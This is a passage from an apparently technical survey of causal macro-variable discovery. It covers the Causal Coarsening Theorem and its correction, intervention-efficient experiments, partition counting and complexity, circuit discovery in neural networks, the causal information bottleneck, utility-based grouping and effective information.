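The theorem's original wording was wrong. Under that wording, almost all distributions that produce a given observational partition have a coarser causal partition. In fact, almost none do if any observational group has more than one member. The simplest case has two images, a hidden cause with two states and a yes-or-no outcome. Seven probabilities define the model. Requiring both images to predict the outcome with the same probability adds one equation, which leaves a six-dimensional set of models. Also requiring them to have the same effect on the outcome leaves a five-dimensional set, which has no volume within the six-dimensional one. The two images therefore have different effects in almost all models where they predict the outcome with the same probability.

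Huang and colleagues restate the corrected version of the theorem from 2017. This version holds fixed the causal partition and a *confounding partition*, which groups micro-states that are equally likely in every state of the hidden cause. Among the distributions that fit both partitions, almost none give the same prediction for micro-states with different effects. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, in which Chalupka and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, still has the original wording.

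When two images give the same prediction, we can expect them to have the same effect only if the predictions match because the images share both their effects and their relation to the hidden cause. A researcher who applies the theorem assumes that the system has macro-variables of this kind.

### One experiment per group

If the theorem holds for a system, all members of an observational group have the same effect, so testing one of them is enough. Chalupka and colleagues derive the following procedure:

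1. Learn the observational partition from passive data.
2. Set the system to one micro-state from each observational group and estimate the distribution of outcomes.
3. Merge the groups whose representatives have the same effect.

The experimenter assigns each remaining micro-state the effect of its group's representative, and can train a classifier on these labels to sort new micro-states. The same procedure works for outcomes. The experimenter picks one outcome from each observational group and merges the groups whose representatives are equally likely after every manipulation.

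With the original probabilities for the bars, an experimenter could determine the effects of every possible image by testing just four, and would find chances of 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75. If the experimenter knows only that different effects are at least 0.5 apart, Hoeffding's inequality gives 163 trials per image for 95% confidence, or 652 in total.

The method saves fewer experiments when there are more observational groups, and none if every micro-state predicts something slightly different. A micro-state placed in the wrong group in the first step is also assigned the wrong effect. Testing a second, randomly chosen member of each group would double the number of experiments but provide some protection. In the coincidental example above, where the two kinds of single-bar image are equally common, the second test would have an even chance of exposing the mixed group.

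### The smallest change that should matter

A classifier trained this way has only seen images like those in the passive data, and it may be wrong about others. Chalupka and colleagues look for its mistakes with a *manipulator function*. Given an image i and a target group k, the function returns the image in group k that is closest to i:

M(i, k) = the image i′ with C(i′) = k that minimises d(i, i′).

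Here d measures the distance between two images, and the experiments used Euclidean distance between pixel values. A small change is less likely to disturb the spurious correlate, although the function does not check whether it has.

Nobody knows the true C at the start, so the algorithm uses the classifier's current estimate. It picks images at random, gives each a new target value c, and searches for an image j that minimises

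(1 − α)|C(j) − c| + α d(i, j),

where α sets the balance between reaching the target and staying close to the original. The experimenter then shows the new images to the real system, adds the responses to the training data and retrains the classifier. If a change should have altered the outcome but did not, the classifier has relied on something irrelevant, and the failure becomes a training example. Chalupka and colleagues compare the procedure to training against adversarial examples, which are images with slight alterations that fool a classifier.

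They tested it in the GRATING experiment, which used the horizontal and vertical bars. A neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units first learned the causal labels from passive data using the coarsening theorem. When the manipulator then tried to add or remove the cause, it failed almost 40% of the time. After twenty rounds of testing and retraining, it failed 6% of the time. The manipulator had learned to change the horizontal bar but not the vertical one, and it changed fewer irrelevant pixels. The passive data and one test per group were therefore enough to train a usable first classifier, but making it reliable took further experiments.

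The second experiment used handwritten digits, and the outcome was whether a person saw a particular digit in the image. Ten networks, one for each digit, each altered 1,000 images to make its digit appear or disappear. Five people judged each altered image, the majority decided its label, and the networks trained again on the enlarged data. The failure rate fell over successive rounds. The changes had stayed roughly the same size in GRATING but grew here, because turning a 9 into a convincing 0 means redrawing whole strokes.

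Each round took 50,000 human judgments, so the method can still require a lot of human effort. The digit experiment also does not test the coarsening theorem. Chalupka and colleagues point out that standard image labels are already experimental data, since someone chose the pictures and showed them to people.

### When nobody can intervene

Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, had to stop after the first step of the procedure because nobody can set the winds over the Pacific. They used 13,140 pairs of maps from 1979 to 2014, each pair showing a week's average east–west winds and sea surface temperatures along the equator, and chose to sort the wind maps and the temperature maps into four groups each.

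The El Niño group of temperature maps occurred only when equatorial winds were unusually westerly, and then about a quarter of the time. The La Niña group made up about a third of the weeks with unusually easterly equatorial winds. As a check, the researchers shuffled the weeks at random, which destroys any relation between wind and temperature. The probabilities of the temperature groups were then nearly the same for all four wind groups, as expected.

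The wind groups are causal hypotheses. The shuffling test rules out that their relation to temperature is an artifact of the algorithm, but it does not rule out a confounder. If some slower change in the ocean drives both the winds and the temperatures, the wind groups could predict El Niño without causing it. Temperatures also affect winds by changing the air pressure, and the theorem does not cover such feedback.

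Chalupka and colleagues nevertheless write that the theorem guarantees that all wind patterns within a group have the same effect. Even apart from the feedback, this claim is too strong, because the theorem applies to the exact observational partition, whereas they chose the number of groups themselves and compared average temperatures instead of full distributions. When they asked for more groups, the El Niño and La Niña groups split into smaller ones, which suggests that using four groups had merged some distinctions in the data. They propose testing the hypotheses in a detailed climate simulation, for example by switching the winds from one group to another and checking whether El Niño becomes more likely, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulation.

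### Confounding inside a neural network

An experimenter can set any activation in an artificial network, but confounding can still arise. The input is not a confounder, however, if the micro-state consists of all the activations in one layer and every path from the input to the output passes through that layer. The same activations then lead to the same output whether an input produced them or the experimenter set them, so the observational and causal partitions coincide, and passive runs of the network are enough to find both. This applies only to activations that some input produces, because passive data contain no information about the rest.

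In many networks, connections skip over layers. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its result to a running total that carries earlier results forward. The running total at all positions in the text is therefore a bottleneck, but the output of a single layer is not.

By contrast, one component among several in parallel can predict the output without affecting it. Suppose that units u and v both switch on when an image contains a face, and that the output depends only on v. Unit u predicts the output perfectly, but setting it changes nothing. The input is a common cause of u and the output, so u is like the barometer's needle. The observational partition puts u's on and off states in separate groups, while the causal partition puts them in the same group. Two experiments, one with u on and one with u off, are enough to show that the groups should be merged.

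The theorem can also fail here. If the output were the difference u − v, it would be zero for every natural input, so grouping based on passive data would put both states of u in the same group. Yet changing u while holding v fixed would change the output. Such an exact cancellation has measure zero among all possible models, but a network's design or training could create one.

### Choosing interventions under a budget

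In most research on reducing the number of experiments, the variables are given and the goal is to find which of them cause which. If there are no hidden confounders, N − 1 experiments that each set a single variable are enough to find the causal graph of N variables. If experimenters can set several variables at once, ⌈log₂ N⌉ + 1 experiments are enough, which for 100 variables means 8 instead of 99. *DODO* (Gregorini, Boldrini and Valerio, 2025) presents an algorithm that divides a fixed budget between observing a system and setting each of its variables in turn. In simulated linear systems, the algorithm recovered the graph more accurately than purely observational methods, except with the smallest budgets. It does not group micro-states, so someone would have to construct the variables before using it.

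*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a method closer to the present problem, for finding out what an image classifier responds to. The method starts with a set of candidate models that all fit the passive data. Each step runs the least resource-intensive intervention for which the candidates' predictions differ, and discards the candidates that the result contradicts. The process stops when no intervention within a resource limit could distinguish the remaining candidates. If the correct model was in the original set, every remaining model correctly predicts the effect of every permitted intervention within that limit, up to a chosen tolerance.

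In one test, each image contained three handwritten digits. The first digit determined which of the other two mattered, and the task was to decide whether that digit was 5 or more. In the training images, the colour of the ink matched the value of the digit, so a network could use either shape or colour. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind, but after an edit to a single digit, their answers broke the shape rule 26% of the time. The method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify how a network would respond to edits within the limit. The total size of the edits, measured mainly by how far the colours had to change, was 4.0, compared with 33.9 for edits chosen at random.

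Three of the 18 networks worked like the example of u and v. In every candidate model, a certain unit carried information about the first digit to the rest of the network, but the network used a separate copy of that information, so setting the unit had no effect. Since the candidates agreed about the unit, testing it would not have distinguished between them. When Khanzadeh and colleagues allowed interventions on the unit and raised the cost limit, 97% of the runs on these networks ended in a false certificate. Twenty further interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69% of the false certificates.

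Testing one micro-state per observational group carries a similar risk. The experiments that the coarsening theorem lets us skip are the ones that could show its assumptions are false, so it is worth spending part of the budget on random checks.

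## The number of possible groupings and the cost of searching them

Finding macro-variables takes both experiments and computation. A system with n parts that are each on or off has 2ⁿ micro-states. With 30 parts, there are 1,073,741,824, and an experimenter who tests one per second needs 34 years to try each state once. For an artificial network that runs in a thousandth of a second, the same tests take 12 days. Grouping the states is then comparatively easy. A computer goes through the list once and puts each state in the group with the same effect, or starts a new group if there isn't one.

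Some questions about macro-variables can't be answered this way because they require comparing whole partitions, and the number of partitions grows much faster than the number of states.

### Counting partitions

The number of ways to partition n states is the *Bell number* B(n). Bell numbers follow the recurrence

B(n + 1) = Σₖ (n choose k) B(k), with k running from 0 to n and B(0) = 1.

This is because, for any one of the n + 1 states, some number k of the other n states lie outside its group. There are (n choose k) ways to pick those k states and B(k) ways to partition them, so summing the products over k from 0 to n gives the total. For four states, this is 1×1 + 3×1 + 3×2 + 1×5 = 15.

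| States | Partitions |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 8 | 4,140 |
| 10 | 115,975 |
| 20 | 51,724,158,235,372 |

The panel with three switches has eight micro-states, so its causal partition is one of 4,140 possible partitions. For a system with 30 on-off parts, the number of possible partitions has more than seven billion digits.

### When comparing states is enough

A single pass finds the causal partition because having the same effect is a transitive relation. If i₁ has the same effect as i₂, and i₂ the same as i₃, then i₁ has the same effect as i₃. Comparing pairs is therefore enough to determine the whole partition. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves a similar result for decisions. Grouping states by their full set of best actions gives the unique coarsest partition from which someone can still work out what to do in every state.

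Transitivity fails once the experimenter tolerates small differences. Suppose that three states make a lamp light with probabilities 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and that states may share a group if they differ by at most 0.05. The middle state can join either of the others, but all three can't be together, so there is no longer a unique coarsest partition. With a single yes-or-no outcome, it is still easy to find the smallest possible number of groups. The experimenter can sort the states by probability, group the lowest with every state within 0.05 of it, and repeat from the next ungrouped state. With several outcomes, there is no such order. Dividing items into the fewest groups whose members are all compatible is *NP-complete* if the pattern of compatibility can be arbitrary. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method always finds one quickly,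 and a fast method for any one of these problems could be adapted to solve all of them.

A search is also hard to avoid when the criterion is a score for the whole partition. One such score is effective information, which measures how much an effect reveals about the intervention that produced it. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) gives an example of a small network that scores 1.15 bits without grouping. Merging its states one way raises the score to 1.55 bits, and merging them another way lowers it to 0.18.

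The search is larger still when the goal is a complete high-level model with several variables. In *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022) describe a range of such problems. In the easiest, both models and the mapping between them are given, and the task is only to assess the fit. In the hardest, only the detailed model is given, so the search must determine the number of high-level variables, their values, their mechanisms and which low-level variables each one summarises. They treat this as combinatorial optimisation and leave its complexity as an open question. Their example, about smoking and cancer, was small enough to solve by trying every possibility.

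Checking even one candidate can take a lot of computation. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) compares the two models on every pair of non-overlapping sets of high-level variables, intervening on one set and observing the other. The paper estimates that m variables give roughly 2²ᵐ pairs, though the exact count is 3ᵐ − 2ᵐ⁺¹ + 1, or 57,002 for ten variables. The search repeats these comparisons for every candidate.

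Testing each variable only against its direct causes can shorten the check to m pairs. In a simulated lung-cancer model, this also gave better estimates of how cancer risk changes when an environmental factor is set to each of three levels. The high-level model's risks were 0.445, 0.555 and 0.655. The mapping chosen with the shorter check gave 0.563, 0.730 and 0.807, while the one chosen with a longer check gave 0.194, 0.271 and 0.438. The second mapping was less accurate because it was a compromise between many interventions that had no bearing on the effect of the environmental factor.

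### Coarser causes inside the fundamental ones

In the simulation of bars and neurons, the fundamental cause and the fundamental effect have four values each, but a neuroscientist would more naturally say that horizontal bars cause pulses and vertical bars cause rhythms. Chalupka and colleagues call such coarser pairs *subsidiary variables*. Let C̄ be a coarsening of the fundamental cause C, and Ē a coarsening of the fundamental effect E, each with fewer values than the original. They form a subsidiary pair if

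1. all values of C that C̄ merges give the same distribution over Ē, and
2. different values of C̄ give different distributions over Ē.

The first condition rules out ambiguous manipulations. "Vertical bar" is not a subsidiary cause of "pulse", because an image with a vertical bar produces a pulse with probability 0.8 if it also has a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't. The second condition rules out needless distinctions. Listing "a horizontal bar with a vertical one" and "a horizontal bar without a vertical one" as two separate causes of the pulse would be correct but long-winded.

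A single pass can't find all these pairs because the right grouping of causes depends on how the effects are grouped, and the effects can be grouped in many ways. Algorithm 2 of *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* tries every grouping of the effects. For each one, it adds up the probabilities of the effects in each group, separately for each value of C, and then merges the values of C that give the same totals. This takes only arithmetic on the small table of causes and effects, without new experiments.

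With four effects there are 15 partitions to try. Four of those that divide the effects into two groups give the following results.

| Effect | Neither bar | Horizontal only | Vertical only | Both bars | Resulting cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a pulse | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | is there a horizontal bar? |
| a rhythm | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | is there a vertical bar? |
| both responses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | are there two bars? |
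| any response | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | how many bars are there? |

The first two rows are the neuroscientist's statements, which the algorithm finds without any information about bars or pulses. But the algorithm as printed records all 15 partitions. Ten lead to a coarser cause with at least two values. Of the other five, three merge some effects but leave all four causes separate, one merges nothing, and one merges everything. Someone has to discard those five and then decide which of the ten are worth discussing.

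Chalupka and colleagues offer a test that helps with this choice. Two subsidiary pairs, (C¹, E¹) and (C², E²), are *non-interacting* if

P(E¹ = e₁, E² = e₂ | do(C¹ = c₁, C² = c₂)) = P(E¹ = e₁ | do(C¹ = c₁)) × P(E² = e₂ | do(C² = c₂))

for every combination of values that can occur. The horizontal-bar and vertical-bar pairs pass. An image with both bars produces both responses with probability 0.64, which is 0.8 × 0.8, and the other entries of the table factor in the same way. The pair "two bars, both responses" does not pass when combined with "horizontal bar, pulse". For an image with both bars, the product would be 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.512, but the true probability of a pulse together with both responses is 0.64, since having both responses already includes having a pulse.

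Together, the two non-interacting pairs determine the fundamental variables. Dividing the images by horizontal bars and then by vertical bars gives the four values of C, and pulses and rhythms likewise give the values of E. Chalupka and colleagues regard such pairs as a strong sign of independent physical mechanisms, because almost no systems have subsidiary causes. In a table of arbitrary probabilities, two causes with different effects will almost never give exactly the same total probability for a group of effects. If a vertical bar lowered the chance of a pulse from 0.80 to 0.79, "horizontal bar" would no longer be a subsidiary cause of "pulse". With real data, the method therefore has to tolerate small differences, and the result depends on how large a difference it allows.

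Algorithm 2 is practical when there are few fundamental effects. With 20, a computer that handles a million partitions per second would need about 20 months. Someone who only needs the causes can use a shortcut. Two values of C give the same distribution over Ē exactly when they give the same probability to each group in Ē, so it is enough to find the causes of every yes-or-no effect and combine them for any finer description. Twenty effects can be divided into two groups in 2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287 ways, which the same computer can handle in about half a second.

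### Partition refinement

When a system's micro-state at one moment causes its micro-state at the next, the same partition has to serve for both causes and effects. Whether two states belong together then depends on which of their successors belong together, so the definition seems circular.

Consider a machine with five states. F means that it has failed, and it stays that way.

| Current state | Next state |
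|---|---|
| A | A (0.8) or C (0.2) |
| B | A (0.8) or D (0.2) |
| C | C (0.5) or F (0.5) |
| D | C (0.5) or F (0.5) |
| F | F (1.0) |

A and B have different distributions over the next state, so the rule for the causal partition separates them. But C and D behave identically, and if we merge them into one state, A and B merge too.

*Partition refinement* finds such groups without trying all 52 partitions of the five states. It starts from the distinctions the user cares about, here {F} and {A, B, C, D}. It then repeatedly splits any group whose members have different chances of moving into some group. C and D have a 0.5 chance of moving into {F}, while A and B have none, so the large group splits into {A, B} and {C, D}. A and B both have a 0.2 chance of moving into {C, D}, and no further split is necessary. The result is a three-state machine with exact probabilities. Each split adds at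 least one group, so n states allow at most n − 1 rounds of splitting, and the running time is polynomial in n.

John Hopcroft published a fast version for deterministic finite-state machines in 1971, with a running time proportional to n log n. For Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one and chance, the corresponding property of a partition is called *lumpability*. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted the method to systems in which someone also chooses an action at each step. States in the same group must then have the same chance of moving into each group for every action. Any starting partition has exactly one coarsest refinement with this property, so the order of the splits doesn't affect the result, but the starting partition does. If it had put all five states together, there would have been nothing to split,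 because every state moves into that one group with certainty.

Partition refinement doesn't have to search all the partitions counted by the Bell numbers, because it never has to undo a necessary split. If two states have different chances of moving into a group, and that group is later split, they will still have different chances of moving into at least one of its parts. A problem with many candidates is therefore not necessarily hard.

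### What is provably hard

Partition refinement runs in time polynomial in the number of states, but a system with 30 on-off parts has about a billion states. A short program or circuit can describe such a system without listing its states, and Dean and Givan designed their algorithm to work on compact descriptions of this kind. However, Goldsmith and Sloan (2000) prove in *The complexity of model aggregation* that, given such a description, even checking whether a proposed partition groups states with nearly equal behaviour is coNP^PP-complete. Problems that are complete for this class appear harder than NP-complete ones, because verifying a single counterexample can involve adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of outcomes. Checking for exactly equal behaviour is just as hard. Goldsmith and Sloan conclude that the approach is unlikely to be practical without further assumptions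 about the system or the partitions.

The problem is hard even without randomness. Simas considers deterministic systems with on-off inputs and asks whether someone can remove one input without changing any decision. For a system described by a circuit, this question is *coNP-complete*, which means that a counterexample is easy to check but nobody knows a fast way to show that there are none. One can see why by building, from any logical formula, a circuit that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true and an extra switch is on. The switch is removable exactly when no setting of the other inputs makes the formula true, and deciding that is a standard coNP-complete problem.

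An experimenter with a black box is worse off because they cannot inspect its circuit. If a lamp lights for only one of the 2³⁰ settings of 30 switches, an experimenter who has tried half of them has a 50% chance of not having found it yet. No algorithm can do better without some knowledge of how the system works.

Such knowledge can help a lot. Simas analysed a classifier of handwritten digits that takes 16 image blocks with four possible values each, giving about 4.3 billion possible inputs. The classifier is a decision tree, and each leaf covers a box of inputs that receive the same answer. Comparing the boxes therefore determines which blocks matter without checking every input. Eleven blocks were enough to determine every answer on 510 test images, but 15 were necessary over all possible inputs. For each of the four additional blocks, there was a pair of inputs that differed only in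 the blocks left out but received different answers. A partition that works perfectly on a test set can still merge states with different effects.

Allowing macro-variables to overlap creates another hard problem. Suppose one button lights lamps 1 and 2, another lights lamps 2 and 3, and a third lights all three. The buttons have three different effects, so the causal partition has three groups. But two features are enough to explain these effects, because the third button does what the other two do together. If the effects are written as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each button and a column for each lamp, the smallest number of features that can explain them is the table's *Boolean rank*. Formally, this is the smallest k for which an n-by-m table is the product of an n-by-k table and a k-by-m table, all of zeros and ones, with 1 + 1 counting as 1. Counting the distinct rows,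 which gives the number of groups, takes one pass through the table, but deciding whether the Boolean rank is at most a given k is NP-complete.

### Selecting neurons is a different problem

Much research on neural networks looks for a *circuit*, a subset of the neurons that accounts for some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study networks made of plain layers of neurons. They call a circuit sufficient if running it alone gives the same output as running the whole network. For a given input, deciding whether there is a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons is NP-complete. If the circuit has to work for all possible inputs, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ and probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a failure on every input. The difficulty remains in networks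 with few layers, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of efficient approximation.

Adolfi and colleagues find that one version of the problem is easier. It asks for a sufficient circuit and one neuron in it whose removal changes the output. For a single input, one can find both by removing neurons one at a time until none are left. The output is right at the beginning and wrong at the end, so at some step it changes from right to wrong. The neurons present just before that step form the circuit, and the neuron removed at that step is the one required. The circuit may still contain many neurons that contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods, which also remove one component at a time, in effect solve this easier problem, and that this may be why their circuits often fail on new inputs.

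These results don't carry over directly to macro-variables, because a circuit selects neurons whereas a partition groups their joint states. Three on-off neurons have 8 subsets, but their 8 joint states can be partitioned in 4,140 ways. On the switch panel, selection can at best drop switch c, which leaves four combinations of a and b. Grouping reduces these to two, according to whether a and b differ. Although there are far more partitions than subsets, finding the groups with equal effects is easy with a full table of effects.

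In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a method that simplifies a model only by removing whole variables changed nothing in 38% of the benchmarks, because every variable mattered in at least some states. On the 14 benchmarks where that method helped, another causal partition, C-1, usually gave the smallest models and kept less than 20% of the states in 13 cases. A third partition, C-IT, gave the tightest bounds and the best decisions, so the smallest models were not always the most useful. C-IT took more computation than C-1, and its decisions were good on only 5 of the 14 benchmarks.

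### What practical methods give up

When a score depends on the whole partition and there are too many partitions to try, researchers use heuristics. Griebenow, Klein and Hoel (2019), in *Finding the right scale of a network*, compare three heuristics for grouping a network's nodes so that effective information is as high as possible. Each network describes a walker that moves at random from node to node.

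*Greedy merging* tries combining a node with each of the nodes it points to, the nodes that point to it, and the other nodes that point to the same targets. It keeps a merge if the score rises. The final partition may not be the best one, because the method never reconsiders a merge and can't find two merges that raise the score only in combination. In the worst case, its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of nodes, so doubling the size of the network can make the search take 16 times as long.

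*Spectral clustering* starts with the eigenvectors of the table of transition probabilities, which are patterns across the nodes that one step of the walk only rescales. It discards those with an eigenvalue of zero and weights the rest by their eigenvalues. Each node's coordinates are its entries in these weighted eigenvectors, and a standard clustering routine groups nodes whose coordinates point in similar directions. The method tries several distance thresholds and keeps the highest-scoring partition. Its running time grows only with the cube of the number of nodes, but it may miss the best partition because it scores only a few.

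Spectral methods also fall short of the optimum for a more general reason. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) derives the ideal directions for a coarse description from a related set of patterns, the singular vectors. These vectors can give a node any weight, while a partition has to put each node entirely in one group. In general no partition matches the ideal directions exactly, so the method has to round them to a partition, which can miss the optimum.

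*Gradient relaxation* also starts with partial membership, giving each node a probability of belonging to each group. The score then varies smoothly with these probabilities, so a computer can improve it in small steps, as in training a neural network. If the process converges, each node ends up in a single group. The result depends on the random starting point and the step size, so two runs on the same network can produce different partitions. If the number of steps has a fixed limit, the running time also grows with the cube of the number of nodes, but that limit has to be large.

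On simulated networks of 150 nodes, spectral clustering was several orders of magnitude faster than greedy merging and gradient relaxation, which were slowest on networks whose best description lay between the individual nodes and a few very large groups. Spectral clustering and greedy merging found similar gains in effective information, and gradient relaxation found smaller ones. Griebenow and colleagues therefore recommend spectral clustering. The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but both could miss the same better partition, and 150 nodes have too many partitions to check them all. With ten nodes, a computer could compare the methods' answers with all 115,975 partitions.

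Sampling is another option. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) includes a procedure that arranges a sample of partitions, rather than all of them, by which ones refine which. This limits the computation needed, but it may miss even a very good partition if neither that partition nor one close to it is in the sample.

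## Choosing how coarse the grouping should be

In a noisy or continuous system, the causal partition may leave every micro-state in a group of its own. The simplest remedy is to merge micro-states whose effects differ by less than a fixed tolerance, but no single tolerance suits every problem. A difference of 0.01 matters far more in the chance that a patient dies than in the chance that a lamp lights. Among the alternatives, the causal information bottleneck penalises detail, pragmatic causal feature learning keeps the differences that affect a decision, and effective information favours groups whose effects are easy to tell apart.

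### A price for each bit of detail

The information bottleneck is a method for compressing one variable while keeping the information it carries about another. It works with observed correlations, so it preserves spurious ones too. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, replace the correlations with the effects of interventions. If X is the micro-state and Y the outcome, their method looks for the macro-variable C that minimises

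I(X; C) − β × I_c(Y | do(C)).

The first term is the *mutual information* between X and C, the number of bits about the micro-state that C retains. Two equally common groups retain one bit. The second term contains the *causal information gain*,

I_c(Y | do(C)) = H(Y) − Σ_c p(c) H(Y | do(C = c)),

where H is entropy, here a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is the average amount by which setting C reduces uncertainty about the outcome, and Simoes and colleagues treat it as a measure of control. The trade-off parameter β is the number of bits of detail that one bit of control is worth.

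Suppose four equally common micro-states make a lamp light with probabilities 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.90. The causal partition has three groups. Separating the last two states adds 0.5 bits of detail but only 0.007 bits of control, so it improves the score only if β is above about 70. Separating the first pair from the second adds 1 bit of detail and 0.46 bits of control, so it improves the score if β is above 2.2. For any β between these values, grouping the states into two pairs scores better than either the causal partition or a single group.

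The second pair now contains two different effects, so do(C = c) needs a rule for choosing between them. Simoes and colleagues give every micro-state in a group the same chance of being chosen. They also allow a micro-state to belong to several groups with different probabilities, which lets the search proceed in small steps. The penalty for detail, by contrast, depends on how often each micro-state occurs naturally, so a change in those frequencies can change the best grouping even if every effect stays the same.

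They rewrite the objective for their experiments as (1 − γ) I(X; C) − γ I_c(Y | do(C)), with γ = β/(1 + β). At γ = 0 only compression counts, and at γ = 1, the *full-control* case, detail is not penalised. They prove that if γ = 1 and C has exactly as many values as the causal partition has groups, the causal partition is the only solution, apart from relabelling. The proof uses the fact that a mixture of two different distributions is more uncertain than the two are on average, so merging micro-states reduces control exactly when their effects differ. If C has more values than the causal partition has groups, the causal partition is still optimal, but so are finer partitions that split its groups.

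The hardest of their three tests simulated four mutations in mice, which gives 16 micro-states. Either of the first two mutations alone raises body mass slightly, and both together raise it a lot. The third partly offsets the effect of having both, and the fourth does nothing. The strain of mouse affects both body mass and the last two mutations, so it is a confounder. The correct partition has four groups: neither of the first two mutations, exactly one of them, both plus the third, and both without the third. At γ = 1 the method found these groups in 95% of runs, using only observational data and adjusting for the strain. The ordinary information bottleneck failed under confounding.

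The method's task was easier because the data recorded the confounder and C had the correct number of values. Simoes and colleagues also found that different values of γ often gave the same amount of control, so adjusting γ may not change the grouping. They leave larger problems to future work.

### Differences that affect a decision

A fixed penalty per bit treats all outcomes alike, but people care about some outcomes much more than others. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, build these preferences into the grouping rule. They illustrate the problem with invented figures for a person deciding whether to smoke. The last column gives the expected utility, which is the average value of the resulting life to that person, given their preferences about smoking and age at death.

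| Choice | Dies before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 | 1,772 |
| another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 | 1,729 |
| no smoking | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 | 1,947 |

The causal partition and the corresponding rule for outcomes both give groupings that are of little use to the person deciding. The partition separates the two kinds of cigarette because of differences of at most 0.004. The outcome rule merges death before 50 with death after 90 because the two are equally likely in every row.

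*Pragmatic causal feature learning* instead computes the expected utility of each micro-state i,

U(i) = Σ_j u(i, j) P(j | man(i)),

where u(i, j) is the utility of outcome j after i. It puts two micro-states together if both have the highest expected utility or if neither does. Here that gives smoking and not smoking. It merges two outcomes only if they have the same utility in combination with every micro-state, so early and late deaths stay apart.

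The algorithm takes pairs of micro-states and outcomes, together with the utility of each pair:

1. A regression predicts utility from the micro-state.
2. A clustering routine groups micro-states with similar predicted utilities.
3. The algorithm lists each outcome's utility in combination with the various micro-states, and clusters outcomes with similar lists.

If the data come from passive observation, the groups of micro-states are only observational. The experimenter then tests each group and separates the best from the rest. Kinney and Watson prove a version of the Causal Coarsening Theorem for this step. Regression fits better here than in ordinary causal feature learning because expected utility is an average, so comparing averages loses no information about it.

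In a simulation with four micro-states and 10,000 samples, causal feature learning merged states −1 and 1 because they predicted the same outcomes. The pragmatic method kept them apart because utility depended on the state as well as the outcome, and their expected utilities were 4.50 and 7.50. It merged −2 and 2, which both had an expected utility of 2.25, while causal feature learning kept them apart because they predicted different outcomes. Kinney and Watson also reanalysed the Pacific wind data for an imaginary person who strongly prefers sea temperatures near 26°C. They asked for four groups, but only one wind pattern stood out, an extreme version of the westerly winds associated with El Niño.

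The rule for causes never produces more than two groups, which is very coarse. A smoker who cannot quit would want to know that Marlboro is the better of the two remaining options, but the partition puts both in the same group. The partition is also unstable, because adding a fourth option with an expected utility of 1,950 would mean that not smoking was no longer the best choice and would be grouped with the cigarettes. Grouping micro-states by similar expected utility, as the second step of the algorithm does, avoids both problems.

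Kinney and Watson consider the objection that such a method discovers nothing about the system and only reflects the user's preferences. They answer that scientific discovery always depends on goals. The macro-variables depend on effects learned from data as well as on the user's utilities, so two people with different preferences can get different macro-variables from the same experiments.

### Effective information

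Erik Hoel and colleagues use a score that requires neither a price nor a set of preferences. Imagine setting a system to each of its n states equally often. *Effective information* is the average divergence between the effect of each intervention and the average effect:

EI = (1/n) Σᵢ D(P(Y | man(i)) ‖ P̄), with P̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ P(Y | man(i)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) log₂(P(y)/Q(y)), which is zero only if P and Q are the same. The score equals the mutual information between the intervention and its effect. It is high if the interventions have predictable effects that differ from one another. Hoel and colleagues use the term *causal emergence* for cases where a coarsening has a higher score than the micro-level description.

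Consider a system in which states 1, 2 and 3 move at random among themselves, while state 4 stays put.

| Current state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average effect gives each state a probability of 1/4. For each of the first three states, the divergence is 3 × (1/3) × log₂((1/3)/(1/4)) = log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. For state 4 it is log₂(1/(1/4)) = 2 bits. The effective information is therefore (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.81 bits.

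Merging the first three states leaves two macro-states, each of which transitions to itself with probability 1. The average effect is now (1/2, 1/2), both divergences are log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and the score rises to 1 bit.

The score rises because the merger changes how often each micro-state is set, not because the merged description adds information. Before the merger, three in four interventions set the system to state 1, 2 or 3, and afterwards only half do. If the experimenter kept the original three-to-one ratio after merging, the score would still be 0.81 bits. For a fixed distribution of interventions on the micro-states, merging can never increase the mutual information, so any gain in effective information must come from changing that distribution.

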